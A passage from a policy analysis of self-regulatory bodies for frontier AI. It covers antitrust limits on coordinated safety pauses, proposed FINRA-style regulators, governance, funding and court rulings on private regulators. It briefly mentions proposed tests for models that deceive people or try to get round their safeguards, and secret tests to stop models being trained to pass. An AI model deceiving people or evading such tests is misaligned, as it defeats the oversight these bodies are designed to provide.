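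The exchange's members also charged fixed minimum commissions, which in most industries would be plain price-fixing. Yet in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court found the commissions immune from antitrust law because the SEC could change them and had actively reviewed them. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Court protected investment banks from antitrust claims over share offerings, partly because the SEC already regulated the conduct in detail. Lower courts have also protected SROs from private damages claims over their regulatory work.

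Immunity does not cover everything members do. The Nasdaq dealers who avoided odd-eighth quotes belonged to a supervised SRO, but the SEC had never approved that practice, and the Justice Department could bring its antitrust case.

The supervision also has to be genuine. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which told teeth-whitening businesses to stop work. The board was formally a state agency, but the Supreme Court denied it immunity in 2015 because no disinterested official supervised its actions.

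Encouragement from officials does not give competitors antitrust immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Court replied that officials without legal authority to approve the scheme could not give the companies immunity, even if they had "winked at" it. The White House's request that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on standards therefore gives them little legal protection. A body that wanted to order a pause would be much safer if a supervising agency had statutory power to approve the order and used it.

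### A real risk or a convenient excuse?

Developers have complained about antitrust law for some time. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reports that Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on safety cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other about attempts to copy their models. Some experts have also questioned Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave companies such as Apple and Microsoft early access to a model to find security flaws. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* quotes a warning that the coalition might violate Section 1.

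The argument became public on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for developers to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies, claiming that they had made an illegal deal and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking for an exemption.

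The suit shows that the companies can be sued quickly, but not that they did anything wrong. To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that a public exchange of essays and posts amounted to an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case against telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories, because similar behaviour alone did not suggest a conspiracy. The AI plaintiffs can also point to the chief executives' public endorsements of the same proposal. Even a weak case can cost years of legal fees, and each company that loses a price-fixing or output case can be liable for the whole group's damages.

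Critics doubt the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said, giving his personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulations could keep out newcomers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse". Altman also weakened the case for an exemption by saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one to start giving the public more confidence. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins also thinks developers have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid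 Antitrust Debate*).

The excuse is weak for joint testing, incident reports and open safety standards, which developers can mostly pursue under existing law, but much stronger for a binding pause. Altman's remark does not contradict this, because he was talking about consistent safety requirements, not a joint halt. But the critics have reason to worry about the scope of the request. Law360 reports that the companies sought a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown, which sounds like considerably more than permission to talk about safety.

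### Ways out

The simplest remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. Their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors described "safety zones" for agreements the agencies were unlikely to challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over FTC Commissioner Andrew Ferguson's dissent, and in February 2026 asked the public what should replace them, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies issued a joint statement on useful cooperation between competitors, which the law firm Pillsbury cites as an example of targeted guidance. New guidance could specify when the agencies would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason, but it would not bind courts, private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

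Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A letter suits a detailed proposal, such as a scheme for auditing unreleased models, but has the same limits as guidance. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an exemption, but many favoured guidance or review letters. One doubted that, after the engineers' case, the agencies could weigh safety against competition at all.

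The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Under section 708, the president can approve a voluntary agreement between companies to help provide for the national defence, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But the law exists mainly to get companies to produce more, and the president would have to explain how producing less helped national defence. Cooperation against AI-driven cyberattacks would be easier to justify.

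Congress could go further. Under an existing law, courts judge registered joint research ventures by the rule of reason and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, but the law excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests extending it to temporary restrictions that are tied to a specific danger and subject to outside review. He also suggests copying the 2015 exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Some senators oppose it, including Josh Hawley, who said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. A law requiring developers to pause in defined circumstances would avoid the antitrust problem, because developers who paused to obey it would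 not be conspiring with each other.

Without any of these, each developer can adopt its own limit and hope that others follow. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones is one such limit, and Pachocki's common limits on loss could start the same way. Developers would have to be careful about how they invited others to join. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with analysts to offer its only rival terms for ending a price war. The FTC could act whether or not the rival accepted. Parallel limits are also less reassuring than an agreement, because a developer can drop its limit whenever it likes.

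By early December 2026, no US authority had issued guidance on AI safety agreements, approved a pause or granted an exemption, as far as public reports show. A senior US official had said only that enforcers needed to hear more before judging the proposals, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. However, the treaty allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable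 and enough competition remains. The EU's Court of Justice has also accepted some professional rules that serve the public interest, such as a Dutch ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants. But in its 2023 ruling on football's European Super League, the court held that this leniency towards professional rules does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and an agreed pause could easily count as one.

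## Which designs have been proposed for AI, and who would control them?

Frontier developers already have a trade association for safety, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates how its members manage risk, among other activities. Thomas reported in April 2026 that every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. He calls the Forum a "proto-SRO" because it lacks FINRA's legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. A developer that dislikes the Forum's standards can stay out. Ansari says any voluntary scheme produces a floor "that binds only the signatories".

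The best-known proposals of 2026 would create one body to cover all frontier AI. Other designs would let several private regulators compete, or would rely on outside audits.

### One body for the whole frontier

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). The industry would pay for it, and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee it. A company would become a member by training a model with 10²⁶ operations, until the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology replaced that threshold with a test of dangerous abilities. Each member would publish its own safety framework and hire an audit firm to check each year that it had followed the framework. Before releasing a major new model, the member would also have to attest that it had followed it.

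Google would limit what these audits could find. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards (developers' fact sheets about their models). They would therefore depend on the developer's own account, as Madoff's examiners depended on his. Companies could respond to problems before the auditors finished their report, and the report would go only to the FARO. Google expects tests of the models themselves to follow once there are agreed standards, but gives no date. Its paper also includes no penalty for a member that fails, and Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as "voluntary".

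In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposing a standards body that would test models itself, with help from federal agencies and the US national laboratories. It would look for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

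Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the review as lasting at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", which caps the testers' time rather than setting a minimum wait for developers. By comparison, METR spent 11 weeks studying the pace of research at one company. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the proposal and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, also saw merit in it.

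Thomas worked out the powers of such a body in more detail than Google or Hassabis did. In his design, Congress would make membership compulsory for American frontier developers and build a supervising agency from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models. One group of the SRO's staff would draft the rules, and another would test models and audit developers at every stage, from choosing training data to monitoring a model after release. The SRO could order extra tests or stricter monitoring, while the agency would concentrate on suspensions and large fines.

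Developers would also appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO to sign off tests. The risk of losing that licence would give them a good reason to resist managers who want to hurry. The officers would form a committee that could communicate directly with the SRO's board.

### Competing regulators and outside audits

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), co-written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that every company the government wants to regulate be required to buy the services of a licensed private regulator. The government would set goals, and the regulators would decide how to achieve them and could fine their clients. The government would check whether the regulators achieve its goals, as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) had already proposed. Several regulators would compete in each field, and a company could switch to one that does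 the job more cheaply or efficiently. This competition is supposed to produce better methods of regulation, including ones that use AI.

Thomas doubts that this would save work, because the government's experts would have to develop and run their own tests to know whether the private regulators' results were valid.

Ball drew on Hadfield and Clark for his own plan, but made joining optional. Each developer that joined would get the liability shield in return for a yearly audit by a licensed regulator. The shield would cover harm that customers do with a model, but not harm from the developer's own use of it. Nor would it protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a regulator neglected its job, the government could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their shields at once. A careful developer would therefore avoid a regulator known to be lax.

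This threat is probably weaker at the frontier than it sounds. If most leading developers chose the same regulator, officials would have to remove the whole industry's protection to punish one failure, and they might well hesitate. If each developer chose a different regulator, Thomas points out, a careless developer would have no fellow members to put pressure on it. The regulator would also depend on a handful of clients for its income, and TRUSTe's record shows that a certifier may overlook failings when it earns fees only from those it certifies.

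California has enacted a law, SB 813, that is similar to Ball's plan but milder. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. That analysis describes a January version, which would have created a state AI standards commission. The governor signed the final version on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. But developers don't have to use one, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues. Thomas wrote in April that the bill could give verified companies liability benefits, but Kalkar and colleagues mention none in their account of the final law.

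Illinois went further in July with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have their catastrophic risk assessments independently audited every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the law gives no one the authority to approve them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the toughest state bills have made little progress, while modest ones that follow existing industry practice have become law. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before Congress, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

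The table compares the eight main designs. The last column shows whether each one would limit how fast developers advance.

| Design | Who takes part | Who writes the rules | Who tests or audits | Who pays | Penalty for developers | Limits pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Volunteers | Each developer, with shared guidelines | Mostly developers | Members | None in law | No |
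| Google's FARO | Developers above a threshold | The FARO, with an agency veto | Audit firms | Industry | None named | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers whose models reach a benchmark score | The body | The body and federal agencies | Mostly industry | Eventually, no US release | Perhaps, in an emergency |
| Thomas's supervised SRO | US developers above a threshold | The SRO, or the agency if it fails | SRO staff | Levy on compute | Suspension and fines | No, but it tests internal models |
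| Regulatory markets | Companies the government selects | Private regulators | Private regulators | Regulated companies | Fines | Only if government makes it a goal |
| Ball's private governance | Volunteers | Private bodies | Private bodies | Probably developers | Loss of liability shield | No |
| California's SB 813 | Volunteers | Each verifier sets out its methods | Designated verifiers | Probably developers | None for staying out | No |
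| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | State legislature | Independent auditors | Probably developers | State enforcement | No |

### Who decides which companies count?

FINRA has about 3,200 members, but Thomas expects an AI body to have "perhaps, a dozen". The threshold for joining would matter much more in a group that small, because it would determine who bears the cost of the rules and who votes on them.

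Established developers could gain from a threshold set too low or too high. A low one would burden small companies with tests designed for large ones. A high one would spare small companies at first, but let the largest write rules that newcomers would have to obey once they caught up. Thomas wants to include start-ups developing new models, so that somebody represents their interests. He argues that following the rules would cost them little compared with the billions that frontier training costs.

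That is true of a company that trains an enormous model from scratch, but less true if the threshold depends on ability, as Hassabis proposes. Ball expects the cost of any given AI ability to fall about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a company could match a $1 billion model two years later for $10 million, and the tests might then be a serious expense. Hassabis would avoid this by updating the benchmarks regularly. A threshold set at a fixed amount of compute has the same problem as one set at a fixed score, and it can also miss an efficiently trained model such as GPT-5.

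Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, because developers now update their models so often that it is hard to tell one from the next. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which companies to include. Hassabis would leave the choice of benchmarks to the standards body, which would get most of its money from the companies it judged. Thomas would give the job to the supervising agency, with advice from the SRO. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), by Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, also says members shouldn't control the threshold. Thomas's answer looks better because an agency, though it can make mistakes or bow to political pressure, has no model of its own to protect.

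### Votes on a small board

In April Thomas wanted every member company to have a seat on the board. With a dozen members, the board would need 14 independent governors to outnumber the industry by two, making 26 in all. By July he thought such a board would be too large to work, and proposed that members elect a smaller number of industry governors. He would allow each founding company a seat at first if that were politically necessary, but the law would require a switch to elections once membership had grown enough.

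Elections make it harder for one company to push through a rule that suits only itself. But in a body of 12 members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a quarter of the votes even if each company had one vote. If votes depended on revenue or compute, the three might have a majority. Thomas doesn't settle how votes should be counted, but he warns about blocs of companies that own stakes in one another, and Google is an investor in Anthropic.

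Thomas's main protection is a board on which independents outnumber industry governors by two or three. On a board of seven independents and five industry governors, the five could win any vote by staying together and persuading two independents, so the quality of the independents matters at least as much as their number. Thomas would therefore require each new independent to win the support of most of the industry governors and most of the sitting independents. This would keep out people with no standing in the industry, but it would also let three of the five industry governors block a well-qualified critic.

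Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that a board's public representatives may gradually acquire new conflicts of interest, until the board pays less attention to the public than its formal make-up suggests. They call this "composition drift". They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organisations, which the industry would find harder to win over. A simpler safeguard would be to let the independent members choose their own successors, subject to the supervising agency's veto.

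### Borrowed staff and shared ideas

Much of a body's power would lie with the people who write its tests. Thomas would borrow engineers from member companies for the committees that draft the rules, because they know the latest methods. An engineer on loan from Google could hardly avoid seeing Google's practices as normal, and might in good faith recommend a test that Google's models already pass. Google's paper suggests building on Google DeepMind's safety framework and the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines. The Tech Policy Press article *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* complains that Google "is helping define what counts as an AI problem".

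Thomas replies that the SRO should rely mainly on full-time staff loyal to it, and should separate the people who design the tests from those who enforce them. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. An SRO that paid this much could hire from the companies without having to send people back to them.

Even full-time staff may share the companies' assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues report that the few qualified evaluators often belong to the same social and professional circles as the developers' employees and hold similar views about which risks matter. They recommend that evaluation teams also include specialists in settings where people use AI, such as hospitals or schools. Those specialists could spot harms that AI engineers miss, but would be less help in judging whether a company had secretly sped up its research.

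### Whose money?

If a dozen companies paid a body's whole budget in proportion to their size, losing one large member could cripple it. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies whose debt they rated. Under their proposal, only non-industry money would fund the writing of safety standards. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and would have to promise money and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one.

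Thomas would collect a levy from companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. A levy of 0.1% on, say, $500 billion of spending would raise $500 million, enough to employ 500 engineers at the pay he estimates. Congress would set a minimum and maximum rate to keep the body from being underfunded or growing without limit.

The levy would spread the cost, but the money would still come from companies with an interest in the rules. Google, for example, is both a frontier developer and one of the largest providers of computing power. The minimum rate is probably the more important protection, because members couldn't threaten to cut the budget to get a gentler inspection. But the levy would not pay for the neutral standards Nguyen and colleagues want unless Congress also stopped the industry's representatives from deciding how to spend it.

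### How rules could shut out open-weight developers

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model later or monitor how people use it. Ball notes that users can also remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power. A rule that required every frontier developer to monitor its users would therefore amount to a ban on open-weight frontier models. Companies that sell access to closed models could sincerely vote for such a rule on safety grounds, but they would also benefit from losing a cheap competitor.

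They might also be right. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, being unable to take it back after its release would be a serious problem. The best test of such a rule is whether it targets a danger or a business model. A limit on how much help a model may give with a weapon, after users have tried to remove its safeguards, applies to everyone and measures the danger directly, unlike a requirement to log customers' conversations.

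Hassabis would put representatives of open-source developers on the board, but one or two seats would not protect them if the other members voted together. Thomas would have the supervising agency, rather than the SRO, make the rules for open-weight models. Competitors would no longer write those rules, but companies that only deployed open-weight models would have no vote on them either. He also suggests a register of foreign open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests. Companies offering a registered model would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards. Ball would let open-weight developers have their own private regulator, which would understand them better but might also be the most lenient.

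### Would a government regulator be better?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is among the critics who doubt that companies should set the terms of their own oversight. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he calls for ways to make developers decide in the public interest. He makes a similar complaint about the White House accord in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026). In an earlier Brookings article, *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, he asked for enforceable standards that apply to everyone, to prevent a race to the bottom.

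A supervised SRO with compulsory membership could in principle provide that, so Wheeler's objection applies mainly to the voluntary schemes, including the first stage of Hassabis's plan. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, according to Kahn. Hassabis's condition for moving to compulsory rules is that the tests work well, but he sets no deadline and proposes nobody outside the body to judge whether they do.

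Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, allows SROs a small part in regulating AI. But Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues that they can't replace public oversight, and warns against a system that favours a few established companies and their investors. FINRA's critics provide some evidence for his caution. Kahn cites a consultancy, SLCG, which found that FINRA labelled no brokers as restricted in the first year after it gained the power to do so for high-risk brokers, although SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

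The best reply to Steele is that the supervising agency would have final authority. In Thomas's design, it would set the threshold, approve every rule and enforce the rules itself if the SRO did not. Thomas also argues that the public and the agency could watch a dozen companies more easily than the thousands of firms FINRA oversees. That is reasonable, but each AI company would have far more money and political influence than an ordinary broker.

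Congress could instead give a government regulator its own funding and let it set its own pay. Thomas concedes this but says that Congress never does so in practice. He overstates this a little, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, already gets its funding from fees from the banks it supervises and sets its own pay scales. But its salaries are far below $1 million, so Thomas is probably right that an ordinary agency would struggle to hire the people who build frontier models.

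Critics who favour free markets worry more about government control. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that SROs gradually become arms of the state. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers over SROs in 1975, and Frazier says the agency now oversees them actively. He expects that an AI body with the power to keep products off the market would face even closer control and lose the speed that justified creating it.

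Frazier would therefore split the work among several small private bodies. One for hacking risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Experts could write and run the tests, but only the government could impose serious penalties. CAISI would set the threshold and a minimum standard for all the bodies. This arrangement would work much better for a model that was dangerous in one particular way than for a race, because no single body would be responsible for how fast a company's models were improving overall.

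Hoefer, who supports a FINRA for AI, would make any compulsory body expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. This would give lawmakers a chance to close a body that had become a cartel. But the companies could also lobby Congress to let a strict body lapse, so its staff might become more timid as the expiry date approached.

### Which designs would leave the race alone?

Google's proposed body would control releases, as would Hassabis's most of the time. Under either plan, a developer could use a new model internally and submit it for review only when it wanted to sell it. Google's annual audits would check how well a company protected its unreleased models from theft, but not how fast it was developing them. Google's permanent threshold would depend on a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not on its skill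 at AI research, which matters most in an AGI race.

Rules about release may still reduce the reward for racing, if rushed models are more likely to fail the tests. Suppose that in Worley's game a rushed AGI fails with probability *f*, and its developer then sells nothing. Against a rival that holds back, a company that races will make an average profit, in trillions of dollars, of

4 × (1 − *f*) − 1.

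*f* must be more than one half for this to be less than the $1 trillion the company would make by holding back. A real company would probably fix the model and try again, so the tests would deter it less than this suggests. A company waiting 30 days for approval would lose sales but not research time. The wait might even encourage it to keep its best model for its own use.

Thomas's design would close much of this gap, because models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests. He also suggests minimum testing periods and a minimum share of revenue for safety, which would slow every member a little. Ball wants regulators to look at everything a company does, including internal work. But his shield would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it gives developers little reason to accept scrutiny of their internal work. A regulatory market would limit the pace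 of development only if the government made that one of its goals.

The state laws would have even less effect on a race. Developers are free to ignore California's. The audits in Illinois would be annual, and at the rate METR has measured, the length of task that AI agents can manage grows about tenfold in a year. Even between the six-monthly assessments proposed in Congress, it would grow roughly threefold.

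Only Hassabis's proposal explicitly includes a slowdown. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) presented this as one of the proposed body's main powers. Hassabis says the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers "if deemed necessary", but he doesn't say who would decide, what the limit would be or how anyone would check that developers kept to it. If the companies could vote on it, those behind would have a reason to support a slowdown and the leader would have a reason to oppose it, whatever the danger. It would be safer to leave the decision to the independent governors, subject to the supervising agency's approval.

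Thomas's plan would let the supervising agency order the SRO to add or change rules, but only on subjects that Congress had listed in the law. His own list covers weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour. Unless Congress added the speed of development, the agency might have no power to order a pacing rule.

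## Can a self-regulator be quick without being drawn into politics?

Companies can set up a private body while a legislature is still holding hearings, and its work need not stop for an election or depend on relations between governments. This is the usual argument for self-regulation in a fast-moving industry, and it was part of the appeal for Worley, who wanted an organisation that belonged to no single country. An intergovernmental body can take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it came into existence in July 1957.

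### Founding, rule-making and stopping

A self-regulator has to be founded, agree its rules and be able to stop a firm, and the quickest route to one of these steps can be the slowest to another. The table gives a dated example of each step. The horse-racing authority is a private body that Congress created in 2020 to police track safety and doping. The Dumfries House Principles are ten voluntary commitments on responsible AI development. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others accepted them about two months after talks began at King Charles's invitation.

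| | Private body | Supervised SRO | Government or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding the body | INPO: nine months after Three Mile Island | Horse-racing authority: about 18 months from the law to the first rules in force | Atomic energy agency: over three and a half years from the proposal |
| Agreeing a rule | Dumfries House Principles: about two months | FINRA's day-trading change: five months from filing | Amendment to the horse-racing law: about six weeks after a court defeat |
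| Stopping a firm | Laifen's advertisements: still online after two years | Alpine Securities: sanctioned in 2022, still contesting expulsion in 2025 | Two Anthropic models: offline for 19 days from 12 June 2026 |

These nine cases suggest that the private route is quicker mainly at founding a body, though they are too few to establish an average, and Congress acted in six weeks only because a large spending bill was about to pass. The private route is by far the worst at stopping a firm that refuses to stop, which is the kind of speed that matters most in an AGI race. A developer can halt its own work faster than any regulator could, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, but then the developer decides whether to halt.

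Founders also save time by leaving hard questions, such as independence from the industry, for later. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives an example from accounting in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). The profession's own bodies set up an international standards committee in London in 1973, and Gadinis says it was "a club" for a quarter of a century. It separated from the industry that paid for it only in 2001, 28 years after it was founded, when the SEC had already refused to recognise its rules.

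### What a private body has to borrow

FINRA's power to exclude brokers and its protection from antitrust suits both rest on federal law. A contract between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can't bind a developer that hasn't signed it. An AI body that wanted binding force, immunity or power over non-members would have to get them from government, and officials would then have a say in how it used them.

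In the US, this is a constitutional matter as well as a political one. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give governmental power to a private body unless an accountable agency keeps the final say. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) describes that final say as the authority to approve, disapprove or modify what the private body does. The doctrine does not apply to a purely voluntary body, because such a body has no governmental power.

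### Alpine Securities and the power to expel

According to National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024), FINRA sanctioned Alpine Securities, a brokerage, in 2022 and later began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA's whole enforcement system was unconstitutional. On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a small part of what it wanted. The court let FINRA continue its proceeding but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or Alpine had missed the deadline to seek a review.

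The court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it would force Alpine to close its securities business, and a later victory at the SEC could not undo the closure, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. The ruling was preliminary. The court found only that Alpine was likely to win on this point and did not decide whether the rest of FINRA's system is lawful. One of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have "invalidated FINRA's activities wholesale", according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*.

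Alpine asked the Supreme Court to stop the entire proceeding. The Trump administration joined FINRA in opposing the request, according to A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA’s Enforcement Powers*, and the Court denied the request on 2 June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that the denial leaves FINRA's structure intact for now but does not settle future challenges.

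It is unclear whether an AI body's order to withdraw a model would be more like a fine or an expulsion. Google could survive a month without its newest model. A start-up with one product might not, and it could argue that an agency must review the order before it takes effect. Withdrawal is therefore the penalty a private body is least able to impose by itself, even though it is the one most likely to prevent harm.

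### The horse-racing cases

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a closer precedent for an AI body than FINRA, because Congress created it recently and its opponents sued early. Congress copied much of FINRA's legal framework but left out one provision, so the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the racing law, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to the authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question them.

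In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that this put a private body above a government agency. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's. All three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking arrangement have accepted it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races*.

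Federal appeals courts disagree about the horseracing authority's enforcement powers. The Sixth Circuit upheld them in December 2025, reasoning that the authority "yields to FTC supervision" and lacks the final say, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The Fifth Circuit struck down the same powers on 11 June 2026. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) objected that the authority could demand evidence, search premises, fine people and ask courts for injunctions, "all without the FTC's say-so". The FTC could review a penalty afterwards, but the court thought that was too late.

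FINRA might survive the same test. According to FBT Gibbons, the Fifth Circuit pointed out that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors, while the FTC can do none of these things to the racing authority. Thomas's design for an AI body already includes a supervising agency that could act if the SRO did not. After this ruling, Congress would be wise to give that agency all the powers the SEC has over FINRA from the start.

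The Fifth Circuit has put its own ruling on hold, and the authority intends to appeal. Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana had already asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the Court filed their petition on 2 June, according to TDN's *Anti-HISA Lawsuit by Three States Asks for Yet Another Go*. The law firm Jones Walker thinks the Court will probably take up the question, but by early December there was no public report that it had decided whether to do so.

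Two other Fifth Circuit rulings bear on who should sit on an AI body's board. The court rejected a claim that the racing authority let people with a financial interest regulate their competitors. The trial judge had found no evidence that its directors had such an interest, but a Google executive voting on a rule for Anthropic would have one. The court also held that the authority was private, so the Constitution's rules for appointing federal officers did not apply to its directors. If the government appointed an AI body's directors to keep the companies from controlling it, a court might treat the body as part of the government and apply those rules.

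Meanwhile, the litigation has reduced the uniformity that Congress created the authority to provide. According to FBT Gibbons, the authority isn't enforcing the law in Louisiana or West Virginia. In April 2026 a judge in Kentucky found its formula for charging fees arbitrary, after the racetrack company Churchill Downs challenged a bill of roughly $2 million. Frontier developers have far more money for lawyers than racehorse trainers do, and a developer with an office in Texas could probably sue in the Fifth Circuit.

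### The president's hold on the supervising agency

Under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal for political reasons. The Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about an FTC commissioner whom President Trump had removed. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

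Under the nondelegation cases, an AI body can exercise binding power only if it answers to an agency, and the agency's leaders can lose their jobs if they displease the president. Closer supervision by the agency makes the body safer in court but also easier for the White House to steer. A president who wanted to beat China above all else, or to help a favoured company, could replace commissioners until the agency vetoed a pacing rule.

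*Slaughter* leaves some limits on the president's control. An agency still has to follow its statute and give reasons that a court can review, and the president can't directly dismiss the SRO's own governors. Presidential control could also make a body stricter, if voters elected a president who wanted that. But developers plan training and data centres years ahead, and they may not trust rivals to keep to a limit that the next president could abolish.

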